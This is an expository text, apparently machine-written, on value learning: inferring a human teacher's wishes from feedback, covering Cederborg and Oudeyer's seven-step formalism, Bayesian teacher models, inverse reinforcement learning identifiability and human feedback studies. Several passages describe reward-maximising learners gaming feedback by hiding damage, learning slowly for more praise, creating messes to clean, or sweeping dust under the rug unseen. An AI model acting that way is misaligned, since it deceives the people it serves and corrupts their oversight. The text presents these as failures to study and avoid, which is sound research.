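# Learning a human teacher's values as assumptions about interpretation, observability and ontology are removed

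## What is the learner trying to find out, and what may it assume?

Value learning is the study of artificial intelligence systems that work out what a person wants from what the person does, and then act on the answer. The person is the *teacher* and the system is the *learner*. A teacher may demonstrate a task, press a button marked "plus" or "minus", make a remark, frown, or glance at a vase the learner has just knocked over. Any behaviour that carries information about what the teacher wants is a *teaching signal*.

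A manufacturer that ships one robot to many homes cannot write the robot's goal down in advance, because it does not know what each household prefers. Even a goal that everyone agrees on has to be written as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and such functions tend to leave things out. Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism for learners*, mention a dust-minimising robot that meets its criterion perfectly by burning down the building. In 2000 Ng and Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers the goal from demonstrations instead. But the system still has to interpret the demonstrations, because the teacher may have slipped or acted on a mistaken belief.

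Cederborg and Oudeyer wanted to define exactly what it means to figure out what a human wants done. They begin in an idealised world where this is ordinary statistical inference, then remove the idealisations in seven steps, ending with a real person in an unstructured environment.

### What the teacher wants and what the teacher praises

A simple way to build a learner is to have it maximise the number of plus presses minus the number of minus presses. Such a learner often does what the teacher wants, but Cederborg and Oudeyer give two cases in which it does not.

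Suppose the learner may have damaged something while the teacher was looking elsewhere. Showing the teacher the possible damage lowers the learner's expected score, because the teacher may press minus, so a system that maximises the score has a reason to hide it. Showing it also makes the teacher's evaluation more accurate, because the teacher then knows what happened. A learner that treats the press as evidence about the teacher's wishes therefore has a reason to reveal the damage, and may even call the teacher over to see whether they press minus.

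In the other case, the teacher gives more praise than blame during training and stops pressing once the learner has mastered the task. Suppose plus presses exceed minus presses by two in each lesson. A system that masters the task in five lessons collects a net score of ten, and one that takes fifty lessons collects a hundred, so slower learning earns a higher score. Cederborg and Oudeyer note that this problem can arise even if every press measures the learner's performance exactly, as long as the presses end when the lessons do.

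*Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) adds two worse strategies. If a teacher gives mostly minuses, a score maximiser could make the interaction so unpleasant that the teacher leaves. It could also make a mess in secret and earn praise for cleaning it up. Cederborg proposes that designers ask whether they would count such a trick as a success. If they would, they were trying to build a reward maximiser and have done so. If they would not, they have built a false assumption about what the teacher's button presses mean into the algorithm. On this view, the maximiser misinterprets the teacher's feedback, and better optimisation only makes the problem worse.

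There is some evidence on what people mean by their presses. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments with a virtual animal-training task, one with feedback on isolated actions and one with feedback to a learner that changed over time. The experiments tested whether teachers expect the learner to maximise its rewards or to read each reward as a comment on the action it has just taken. Both favoured the second account. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, compared the same two accounts and reached the same conclusion.

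Cederborg reports that when an agent moved to a bad location and then took a series of good steps back to where it had started, people gave more positive than negative feedback over the round trip. A system that maximised total feedback would repeat the trip for as long as the teacher kept pressing the buttons. He also reports that neither of the models tested captured everything people did with the buttons, so "a comment on the action" is a better but still incomplete interpretation of the feedback.

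Maximising the score is still the right policy if the teacher knows everything relevant, judges absolute performance and never tires of giving feedback. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore treat it as one *interpretation hypothesis* among others, meaning a possible account of how signals arise that the learner can test against observations, revise or discard.

Imitation is no safer as a definition of success. An earlier formalism by Nehaniv and Dautenhahn scores an imitator by its distance from the demonstrator, with zero as the ideal. If the demonstrator throws a basketball at a hoop and misses, the perfect imitator deliberately misses in exactly the same way. A human onlooker would easily see what the thrower was trying to do. Cederborg's example of a teacher eating sweets in front of the television is harder, because the teacher does what they set out to do. The damage to their teeth is predictable,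 but they may well not want a robot to find a more efficient way of causing it.

*What is ambitious value learning?*, a post on AI alignment theory, distinguishes imitation from value learning by what each could achieve. Imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a system that learned an explicit utility function capturing what people care about could exceed it. The post grants such a system unlimited computing power and any data on human behaviour, including the reactions of people in simulated worlds with false memories of how they got there. Even this much data does not remove the need for assumptions about the teacher. The post's author concedes in the discussion below it that the learner would still need a good model of the mistakes people make.

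### The terms of the problem

A *world state*, s, is a full description of the world at one moment, including where the dust is, where the furniture is, and whether the teacher is in the room. An *action*, a, is something the learner can do in that state. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. In the simplest setting, the learner only has to produce a policy.

The *utility function*, u*, gives every pair of state and action a number, which is higher the more the teacher would want that action in that state if the teacher were fully informed, future consequences included. The asterisk marks the true function, as opposed to the candidates u that the learner considers. Cederborg and Oudeyer judge the learner by a single quantity, the expected utility of its policy when the world state is drawn at random:

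E[u*(s, π(s))]

Presses of the plus button do not appear in this expression, and neither does resemblance to a demonstration.

The *teacher model*, Ω, is the rule that turns what the teacher wants and perceives into a teaching signal. In the 2014 formalism, it takes the current state and action, the history of earlier interactions and a utility function, and outputs a signal, usually with some randomness. One example in that work is a teacher whose demonstrations are perfect with probability 0.8 and random otherwise. Another teacher scores each action by its utility minus the average utility of the learner's previous six actions. A good action scores zero if the previous six were just as good, so the model needs the history as an input. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) add the trainer's strategy. In their algorithms, feedback depends on both the behaviour the trainer wants to teach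 and how the trainer teaches it, so even a lack of feedback can carry meaning.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that the learner gives to its hypotheses before it sees any data. *Bayes' rule* turns a prior into updated probabilities once a signal f arrives:

P(u | f) = P(f | u) · P(u) / Σ P(f | v) · P(v)

The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate utility functions v. A hypothesis gains probability if it predicted the signal better than the other candidates did on average, and loses probability if it did worse. The term P(f | u), the chance of this signal if u were the true function, comes from the teacher model. Without any teacher model, the learner has no value for this term and so learns nothing from the signal.

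Cederborg and Oudeyer leave the form of the teacher model open. Much of the later theory fixes it with a formula borrowed from statistical physics. A *Boltzmann-rational teacher* chooses option a in state s with probability

P(a | s, u) = exp(β · u(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · u(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the available options b. Better options are more likely, but no option is impossible. The number β, zero or greater, sets how reliably the teacher picks the better one. With two options worth 1 and 0, a teacher with β = 0 chooses at random, one with β = 1 picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 3 about 95 per cent. The formula makes the arithmetic convenient, and it also embodies a claim about people: that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. The eater of sweets is a standing objection to it.

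*Observability* is how much of the world state a party perceives. Full observability means perceiving all of it, and partial observability means perceiving only some, so two different states can look the same. The learner and the teacher can differ in what they observe. For example, a robot with a camera under the sofa sees things its owner does not.

The standard model for acting under partial observability is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At every step the world is in some state that the agent cannot see directly. The agent acts, and the state changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent then receives an observation that gives partial information about the new state. It keeps a running probability for each possible state and uses these probabilities to choose its actions, aiming to collect as much reward as it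 can over time.

Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that a POMDP deals with uncertainty about the world but not about what counts as success, since the designer has already supplied the reward. They describe an intermediate case between a POMDP and their own problem, in which the agent observes no reward signal and the reward is one of the hidden states. The agent then needs hypotheses about what raises or lowers the reward, and about how the reward shows up in things it can observe. It can test rival hypotheses by choosing actions for which they predict different observations.

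An *ontology* is the set of concepts and states an agent uses to describe the world, together with the agent's account of how those states change and how it observes them. A householder's ontology contains rugs, guests and tidiness, while a robot's may contain distances, surfaces and patches of colour. When two parties share an ontology, each can already represent the things the other's wishes refer to, such as "the dust".

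### Seven steps from the ideal case to a real teacher

At the start, the learner knows everything except u*. Both the learner and the teacher see the whole world and every signal, and the teacher also knows how good each action is, taking its consequences into account. They use the same correct ontology, and the learner knows exactly how the teacher's signals arise. The table gives the order in which Cederborg and Oudeyer remove these assumptions.

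| Assumption removed | What is newly unknown | What still defines success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None: the starting case | u*, which comes from a known distribution | The expected u* of the learner's policy |
| 2. The learner knows the teacher model | Ω, which comes from a known distribution | The same quantity |
| 3. The learner works from a fixed set of data | Which actions will bring useful signals, and what will make the teacher stop or lose interest | The same quantity, for the final policy only; conduct during learning does not count |
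| 4. The teacher sees the whole world | What the teacher believes about the state and about the learner's action | u*, which may now depend on the teacher's beliefs as well as on the facts |
| 5. The learner sees the whole world | The world state, which the learner must estimate from sensor readings | u*, as before |
| 6. The learner knows how likely each teacher model is | The right prior over teacher models | u*, though nobody can observe its values |
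| 7. The teacher has a utility function in their head | Whether any such function describes the teacher's wishes | Informed preferences: what the teacher would want the learner to do if they knew and understood everything they consider relevant |

The problem in step two is well defined, because every possible history of interactions has at least one policy with the highest expected utility, given what the learner knows. But finding that policy may take more computation than anyone has, and Cederborg and Oudeyer expect to need approximations even in step one. The early steps make clear what is being approximated. Step seven has no numerical success value, but every pairing of a learner with a simplified set-up does, according to the thesis *A Formal Approach to Social Learning*, which contains an earlier version of the scheme.

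The steps also differ in whom they affect. Removing the teacher's full view changes little in the mathematics, since the learner never had access to the values of u*. But according to the authors it changes everything in practice, because the learner must now keep track of what the teacher can see. Step seven, which removes u*, changes the mathematics more than the practice. A learner in step six already cannot tell its situation from an encounter with an actual human, so removing u* changes nothing it computes. It does affect whoever wants to judge the learner afterwards, because they can no longer use u* to do so.

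At step six, the learner is no longer guaranteed to do well by the teacher's standard. A designer can still give it a starting set of hypotheses, which amounts to a prior, and the learner can still choose the best policy under that prior. But if the starting assumptions are wrong, that policy may be a poor one by the teacher's standard. A learner with records from many teachers could in principle estimate how common each kind of teacher is, which would reduce the problem.

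The assumption that teacher and learner share an ontology has no row of its own. Cederborg and Oudeyer state it in step one and repeat it in step four, where the teacher's beliefs about the world may be wrong but still describe a state in the same space as the true one. The teacher can believe that the dust is in the bin when it is under the rug, but cannot yet have a concept for which the learner has no counterpart. No later step explicitly drops this assumption. In step five, sensor readings and internal states replace world states on the learner's side. At the end of step six, Cederborg and Oudeyer write that only the existence of u* still separates the set-up from an unstructured real environment. Real environments do not come with a shared list of states, so the assumption must have been dropped implicitly, somewhere in steps five and six.

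Their treatment of step seven fits this reading. In that step, the learner works with sensor readings and more abstract spaces that it derives from them, and an informed teacher is one who has acquired missing concepts as well as missing facts.

The authors say that very little changes in theory at step five. That is a fair judgement of the learner's calculations, but less so of the definition of success, because the function u* still takes a world state as its input. Once the parties no longer share a description of the world, someone has to specify whose concepts are used to describe that state. The seven steps don't address this problem, but later work takes it up through ontology mapping, which matches states in one description to states in another.

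### A robot, a flat and some dust

A small example makes the effect of each assumption easier to calculate. It adapts a case that Cederborg and Oudeyer use, with illustrative numbers.

A robot cleans a flat for a teacher who wants one of two things. Under hypothesis C, the teacher wants the dust gone. Under hypothesis L, the teacher wants the flat to look clean. The robot starts with a prior of 0.5 for each. It can vacuum the dust up, sweep it under the rug or leave it where it is. Either kind of teacher approves of vacuuming and disapproves of leaving the dust in view, but only a teacher who wants the flat to look clean approves of sweeping the dust under the rug.

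The teacher presses "plus" with probability 0.9 after an action they approve of and with probability 0.2 after one they do not. The 0.9 allows for lapses of attention. The 0.2 allows for slips of the finger and for the kindness of people who encourage a robot that has been doing badly. Together these numbers are the teacher model, and they give the following chances of a plus when the teacher sees everything:

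| Action | If the teacher wants the dust gone (C) | If the teacher wants the flat to look clean (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the dust up | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sweep it under the rug | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Leave it | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Vacuuming is safe under both hypotheses but takes longer, so a robot that could establish L would have a reason to sweep when time is short.

The table applies only while the teacher is watching. If the robot sweeps the dust under the rug while the teacher is out, a teacher who wants the dust gone comes back to a floor that looks spotless and presses plus with probability 0.9, even though they would have disapproved if they had seen the robot do it. A robot that maximises plus presses should therefore wait until the teacher leaves before sweeping dust under the rug, whereas a robot trying to find out whether C or L is true should do it while the teacher is watching.

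## What can be learned when the learner knows how the teacher's signals arise?

In step one only u* is missing, and the learner has to produce a policy from a fixed record of past interactions.

### From signals to a policy

Suppose the record shows the robot sweeping dust under the rug in full view of the teacher, who does not press plus. A teacher who wants the dust gone (C) withholds the plus with probability 0.8, and one who wants the flat to look clean (L) with probability 0.1. Starting from 0.5 for each, Bayes' rule gives

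P(C | no plus) = 0.8 · 0.5 / (0.8 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 0.5) ≈ 0.89

Further signals multiply in. If h is a record of n interactions, each with a state s, an action a and a signal f, then

P(u | h) ∝ P(u) · P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, u) · … · P(fₙ | sₙ, aₙ, u)

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. (If the teacher also reacts to earlier events, each factor depends on those too.) A second sweep without a plus takes C to 0.98. A plus after the second sweep would instead bring it back down to 0.64, since one of the two reactions must have been a lapse or a kindness. Vacuuming adds nothing however often the robot does it, because both kinds of teacher press plus with the same probability.

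The learner then picks, in each state, the action with the highest utility averaged over the hypotheses that remain:

π̂(s) = the action a that maximises Σ P(u | h) · u(s, a)

To apply this, the robot needs utilities as well as probabilities. Suppose vacuuming is worth 0.9 to either teacher, because it takes a while, and sweeping is worth 1 under L and 0 under C. Leaving the dust is worth 0. Sweeping is the better choice only if L has a probability above 0.9. One plus after a sweep raises the probability of L to 0.82 and a second raises it to 0.95, so sweeping becomes the better choice only after the second plus.

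The success measure E[u*(s, π̂(s))] can be used to calculate how much the data help. A robot with no data vacuums and scores 0.9. A robot with a record of two sweeps in view averages about 0.92 over both kinds of teacher, and one that knew u* would average 0.95. The data improve the average score but can mislead the robot in particular cases. With a teacher who wants the dust gone, both sweeps receive a mistaken plus 4 per cent of the time. In those cases the robot sweeps, and its expected score falls from 0.9 to 0.86. Knowing the teacher model lets the learner choose the policy with the highest expected score given its data, but doesn't guarantee that it is right about a particular teacher.

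The calculation is trivial with two hypotheses. For a continuous, high-dimensional space of utility functions, Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest tracking a limited set of candidates. After each interaction, the learner reweights the candidates, adjusts their parameters, discards those that predict badly and keeps the rest from clustering in one region of the space.

### Demonstrations as the signal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the case of step one in which the signals are demonstrations and the teacher acts optimally or nearly so. Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended it for modelling how humans and animals learn and for giving an artificial agent a reward function to act on.

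In this literature, a *reward function* R(s, a, s′) scores a single step from state s, by action a, to the next state s′. An agent adds up its rewards over time, multiplying each by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The *optimal Q-value* of taking action a in state s is the highest expected total the agent can get if it starts with that action. This value includes future consequences, so it serves as u*(s, a) here.

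The learner usually models the teacher as Boltzmann-rational with respect to Q-values. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the task as planning in reverse, where the posterior over rewards is computed from the product of the observed actions' probabilities. Finding those probabilities takes a lot of computation because the learner has to know what the teacher would have done under each candidate reward, and a naive algorithm solves a new planning problem for each candidate. Ramachandran and Amir's method changes the candidate reward only slightly at each step, so it can reuse most of the previous solution.

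How much the learner can infer from a demonstration depends heavily on how it assumes the teacher chooses actions. Suppose the teacher in the flat vacuums up the dust. If the learner assumes that demonstrations are perfect with probability 0.8 and otherwise random among the three actions, C rises from 0.5 to 0.93. If it assumes that the teacher is Boltzmann-rational with β = 3, C rises only to 0.68, because a Boltzmann-rational teacher often makes errors that lose little. A teacher who merely wants the flat to look clean loses just 0.1 by vacuuming, so would vacuum 41 per cent of the time under this model.

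### What unlimited data leave open

Ng and Russell noted that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal, a problem they called *degeneracy*. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour optimal. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic that selects the one under which the observed policy outperforms worse policies by the widest margin. A linear program can find this function efficiently, but the learner has no evidence that it is the teacher's.

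When utility functions predict exactly the same demonstrations, more demonstrations don't help the learner choose between them. *Identifiability* is the study of which differences between utility functions could not be resolved even with unlimited data of a given kind. Several such differences remain when the learner's model of the teacher is correct.

One teacher in Cederborg and Oudeyer's examples scores each action by its utility minus the average utility of the previous six actions. Adding a constant, such as ten, to every utility leaves every score unchanged, so the learner cannot infer the constant from the scores.

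A Boltzmann-rational teacher's errors carry information about how much is at stake, provided the learner knows β, which measures the teacher's reliability. With β = 1 and two options worth 1 and 0, the teacher chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time, and doubling the values raises this to 88 per cent. If the learner does not know β, it cannot distinguish a teacher who cares twice as much from one who is twice as reliable. A perfectly optimal teacher's choices do not reveal the scale of the rewards, because they stay the same if all rewards are doubled.

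**Potential shaping.** Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Entering the kitchen now adds 9 to the robot's reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. A longer stay subtracts 1 per step, and the discounted total is again zero. Whatever the robot does from a given starting state, shaping changes its total reward by the same amount, so the ranking of its options stays the same. In terms of Q-values, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states as a theorem that expert behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to such a potential.

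**Redistribution between outcomes.** If an action has several possible outcomes, the teacher's behaviour depends only on their average reward. Suppose vacuuming disturbs the cat half the time. One teacher values an undisturbed cat at 10 and a disturbed one at −8, and another holds the reverse values. Vacuuming is worth 1 on average to both, so they demonstrate it equally often.

If an optimal teacher never enters the cellar, the learner can infer only that nothing there is worth the trip. A Boltzmann-rational teacher eventually takes every available action, so rewards remain completely undetermined only in states the teacher cannot reach. Even in the states the teacher does reach, the learner cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends both limits to continuous states and actions.

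In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out such ambiguities for a range of data sources. For each source, the possible reward functions fall into groups whose members would all produce identical data. If one source's groups are subdivisions of another's, the first source is less ambiguous. The table gives the main results for unlimited data from one fixed environment. A *trajectory* is a complete course of events from a starting state, and a *fragment* is any finite stretch of possible events.

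| Data source | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |
| The exact total reward of every trajectory | Shaping with Φ = 0 at all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Boltzmann-noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with equal Φ at all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational teacher | All shaping; redistribution between outcomes; rewards of unreachable steps |
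| Demonstrations by an optimal teacher | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the teacher visits |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scale and rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, everything but the sign and order of single-step rewards |

The first and last rows differ only in whether the teacher makes mistakes, and the learner can infer more from the teacher who does. With unlimited repetitions, the learner can use how often the teacher prefers each option to work out how much the options differ in value. A teacher who makes no mistakes reveals only their order. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends on the exact form of the Boltzmann noise. Real teachers' mistakes are unlikely to follow that form so closely, so the top of the table is better read as an upper limit on what can be learned in practice.

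Comparisons also look more informative when data are unlimited. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of feedback from a simulated teacher who makes no errors: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections of the learner's attempt, and emergency stops. The reward was a weighted sum of features that the learner already knew, so each piece of feedback ruled out some of the possible weights. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region of possible weights, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region. One demonstration shows that the action chosen at each step is at least as good as every alternative, whereas one comparison gives a single inequality.

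### When the ambiguity matters

A robot that will keep working in the same flat needs only a reward function that leads to the same actions as the teacher's, even if the two functions differ. In Skalse and colleagues' formal definition, an application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if every reward function compatible with the data gives the same result in that application. In a fixed environment, most of the sources they study meet this condition when the application is finding an optimal policy.

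Even error-free comparisons may establish only that the teacher prefers a spotless flat to a tidy one and a tidy one to a dirty one, not whether the teacher prefers an even chance of spotless or dirty to the certainty of tidy. A robot needs to know this when its actions have uncertain results. Asking the teacher to compare gambles provides the missing information, since the answers determine total rewards up to scale and a constant. The advantage of comparisons in Larian and colleagues' results should not be assumed to hold in environments where actions are gambles, because their analysis ranks individual trajectories and their experiments use worlds in which every action has a certain result.

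The scale of a utility function matters while the data still leave more than one candidate. If only one function remains, multiplying it by ten doesn't change what the learner should do. But a learner that averages over C and L has to compare what one teacher would gain with what the other would lose. In the flat, sweeping required a probability for L above 0.9. If a teacher who wants the dust gone cares only a tenth as much, so that all utilities under C are divided by ten, the threshold drops to 0.47. Optimal demonstrations never reveal these relative stakes, so the learner has to take them from its prior, which step one assumes is correct.

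Moving the robot to another flat causes a more serious problem. Suppose the new household has no cat. Vacuuming is now worth 10 to the first of the two teachers above and −8 to the second, and no number of demonstrations in the old flat could have distinguished them. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result for any data source that cannot detect redistribution of reward between outcomes. For every state and action whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, the old data are compatible with any expected reward.

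The theorem requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, and it no longer holds if they depend only on the current state and the action. This is a fair limitation, but people who care about the cat do care about what an action leads to. Comparisons would have distinguished the two teachers, because they disagree about which of two recorded cleanings went better, one that disturbed the cat and one that didn't. But even comparisons give no information about events that were impossible in the old flat.

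Rewards can be identified by assuming more about the teacher. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the learner can identify rewards exactly if it knows a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Doing nothing is not such a policy if the teacher minds dust being left lying around.

A better way is to collect data in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study teachers who balance reward against the randomness of their own behaviour. Because rewards in their setting depend only on state and action, a shaping term has to use the average potential of the next state, so the term depends on the environment's dynamics and on γ. A reward change that leaves behaviour the same in one environment therefore alters it in a sufficiently different one, or under a second discount factor, and demonstrations under both conditions can resolve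 the ambiguity.

Larian and colleagues show that the choice of environment can matter more than the amount of feedback. In their example, two grid layouts share the same two kinds of cell and true reward. Feedback in the first layout yields a reward that works in both, but even unlimited feedback in the second leaves candidate rewards that fail in the first. Their algorithm first chooses the environments that rule out the most candidates, then the questions to ask in each. They tested it on 50 simulated six-by-six grids, holding out ten for evaluation. On those ten, the learned rewards led to optimal behaviour with every kind of feedback, while rewards learned from the same number of randomly spread queries did substantially worse.

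That teacher knew the true reward and how every training grid worked, and never made mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that some ambiguity about the reward will always remain outside very narrow domains, since people can have different reasons for doing the same thing. The ambiguity described so far arises when the learner's model of the teacher is correct and the teacher sees everything. A teacher with a limited view adds more ambiguity, and if the learner must infer the teacher model from the same behaviour as the reward, Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorems apply.

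## How can a learner work out what the teacher's signals mean?

In step two the learner no longer knows the teacher model Ω, only which teacher models are possible and how likely each one is, just as in step one it knew which utility functions were possible. When the teacher presses plus, the learner has to work out both what the teacher wants and how this teacher uses the button.

### Two unknowns in one calculation

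Cederborg and Oudeyer handle both unknowns together. The learner lists every pair of a utility function u and a teacher model Ω. If what teachers want is independent of how they give feedback, the prior for a pair is P(u) · P(Ω). Each pair gives a definite probability to every signal in the record h, so Bayes' rule works for pairs as it did for utility functions alone:

P(u, Ω | h) ∝ P(u) · P(Ω) · P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, u, Ω) · … · P(fₙ | sₙ, aₙ, u, Ω)

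The learner finds the probability of a utility function by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it, and finds the probability of a teacher model the same way.

So far, the robot in the flat has had a judging teacher, who presses plus with probability 0.9 if they approve and 0.2 if they do not. But the teacher might instead be an encouraging teacher, who presses plus with probability 0.9 whatever the robot does. The robot gives each kind of teacher a prior of 0.5, and does the same for each hypothesis about what the teacher wants (C, the dust gone; L, a flat that looks clean). It sweeps dust under the rug in full view and receives a plus.

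| Pair | Prior | Chance of a plus | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, judging | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.07 |
| L, judging | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| C, encouraging | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| L, encouraging | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.31 |

The probability of C falls from 0.5 to 0.38, and the probability that the teacher is encouraging rises to 0.62. If the robot had known that the teacher was judging, the probability of C would have fallen to 0.18.

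Cederborg and Oudeyer describe this calculation correctly in words, but the formulas they print for it contain a slip. The prior of the hypothesis appears inside the sum and again in front of it, so it counts twice. For a single signal f, the correct form is

P(u | f) = P(u) · Σ P(Ω) · P(f | u, Ω) / Σ P(v) · P(Ω) · P(f | v, Ω)

where the upper sum runs over teacher models and the lower one over all pairs of a utility function v and a teacher model. The formula for the probability of a teacher model is the same with the roles exchanged. Equal priors hide the slip because the extra factor cancels. If the robot instead starts with 0.8 for C, a plus for sweeping should lower that figure, and the correct formula gives 0.71. The printed one gives 0.91, so evidence against C would make the robot more confident of it.

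The robot also has to remember the four pairs, not just the two totals. Suppose it next leaves the dust in view and gets no plus. A judging teacher disapproves of this under both C and L, so the missing plus has no direct bearing on C. But it lowers the probability of an encouraging teacher from 0.62 to 0.17, which makes the earlier plus more likely to have meant approval. The probability of C therefore drops from 0.38 to 0.24. A robot that had stored only the totals would have lost this connection and stayed at 0.38.

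The extra uncertainty can also limit how far one kind of evidence can raise L. When the robot knew the teacher model, two pluses for sweeping raised L above the 0.9 needed to make sweeping the better choice. If the teacher might be an encouraging one, no number of these pluses can raise L above two thirds, because an encouraging teacher who wants the dust gone would have pressed plus just as often. But if the robot has also left the dust twice and got no plus either time, two pluses for sweeping raise L to 0.94.

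### How people use the buttons

This works only if the list of possible teachers includes someone like the real one. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore see studies of human teachers as part of the same problem, because those studies supply the hypotheses and their priors. The hypothesis of an encouraging teacher comes from one such study.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement learning with human teachers*, had untrained people teach a simulated robot a new task by controlling its reward signal. People used the signal both to comment on what the robot had done and to guide what it did next, and they gave more positive than negative feedback. According to Cederborg and Oudeyer, similar research found this surplus of positive feedback at the start of teaching, when the learner was still performing badly, so good performance cannot explain it. Some of the surplus was encouragement, because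 people used the reward button less to motivate the learner when they had a separate button for motivation.

Guidance, where the teacher's signal is about a future action, causes a different error. If a teacher presses plus because the robot is turning towards the vacuum cleaner, a learner that credits the press to its last completed action will reinforce whatever it did before turning. A learner that recognises that the press was not about a past action can avoid this error by ignoring the press, even if it cannot tell which future action the teacher had in mind.

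Ho and colleagues tested whether teachers expect a learner to collect rewards or to read them as messages. They showed people a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles, with a path leading to a house and a garden that the dog was supposed to avoid. After each step, the participant responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

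In the first experiment, 39 people responded to 24 single steps, each by a different dog, which together covered every possible move. The researchers then added up the responses along a loop that follows the path for three steps and returns to the start through the garden. A teacher who expects a reward-seeking dog should keep this total from being positive, but the average was +1.20. Of the 39 participants, 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all, so they did not expect the scolding to put dogs off. Given participants' own views of what dogs prefer, 36 had rewarded at least one loop that a reward-seeking dog would repeat instead of going into the house.

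Ho and colleagues' original scale included both biscuits, which are incentives, and praise, which is a message, so it might not separate the two accounts. They repeated the experiment with 80 new people, half of whom could give only physical rewards and punishments and half only verbal ones. Almost the same number in each group rewarded a loop, 36 of 40 in the physical group and 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

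The participants did not all follow one rule, however. In a cluster analysis, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the message account predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a permitted tile, even when the dog was walking away from the house. Most of these 16 mentioned the house in their own descriptions of the task, so they had not simply misunderstood it. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, the earlier report on the same data, used a different measure of similarity and found two clusters of 17. The cluster sizes therefore depend on the measure, but both analyses found the split. The split matters to a learner because a reward for stepping backwards along the path means that the move was correct if it comes from the first kind of teacher, but only that the tile is permitted if it comes from the second.

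People also change how they teach over time. In a second experiment, 37 people taught a single dog that seemed to improve over several days, although its moves were fixed in advance. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and its average total was +0.67. For another 41 people, who saw seven perfect days before the loop, the average was lower, at +0.19, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They still rewarded the correct steps along the way, by about 0.43 on average.

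The way people's praise faded falls between two simple teacher models. A teacher who scores absolute performance would not reduce the reward for a step that is as good as before. A teacher who scores each action against the average of the previous six would have stopped rewarding correct steps well before the end of seven perfect days. A learner that considered only these two models would therefore be wrong about the teacher whichever it chose.

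The same bias towards communication appeared in a third set of experiments, in which people trained working algorithms shown as dogs or children. Some of the algorithms collected rewards, and others interpreted them as messages. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found related evidence in a study of punishment between people, *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. People expected a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. The proportions may not carry over to people correcting a robot at home, which differs from being paid a dollar to teach a cartoon dog.

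Policy shaping is a family of algorithms built on the message interpretation. A plus raises the probability that the learner takes that action in that state again, and a minus lowers it. In the simplest version, the teacher labels each action right or wrong, and each label is correct with some fixed probability, say 0.8. If the learner starts at even odds that an action is right and the action then receives three pluses and one minus, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.94 that it is right. The minus cancels one plus, and each of the two remaining pluses multiplies the odds by four. The learner doesn't add up pluses across states, so it gains nothing by walking in a loop. It also has no reason to end the lesson when the teacher mostly presses minus, because the minuses give it plenty of information about what to avoid. Cederborg reports that policy shaping works well with human teachers.

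The fixed 0.8 is still an assumption about every teacher. Cederborg and Oudeyer describe a more flexible model, based on studies of human teachers, that gives each teacher three numbers: how often they misjudge an action, how often they praise an action they think is right, and how often they criticise one they think is wrong. The last two determine what silence means. Suppose a teacher never misjudges, praises nine right actions in ten and criticises one wrong action in ten. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, and this teacher says nothing about it, the probability that it is right is 0.1. For a teacher who also never misjudges, but praises one right action in ten and criticises nine wrong ones in ten, the probability is 0.9. A learner that interprets silence the same way for both teachers will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

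### A teacher with several habits

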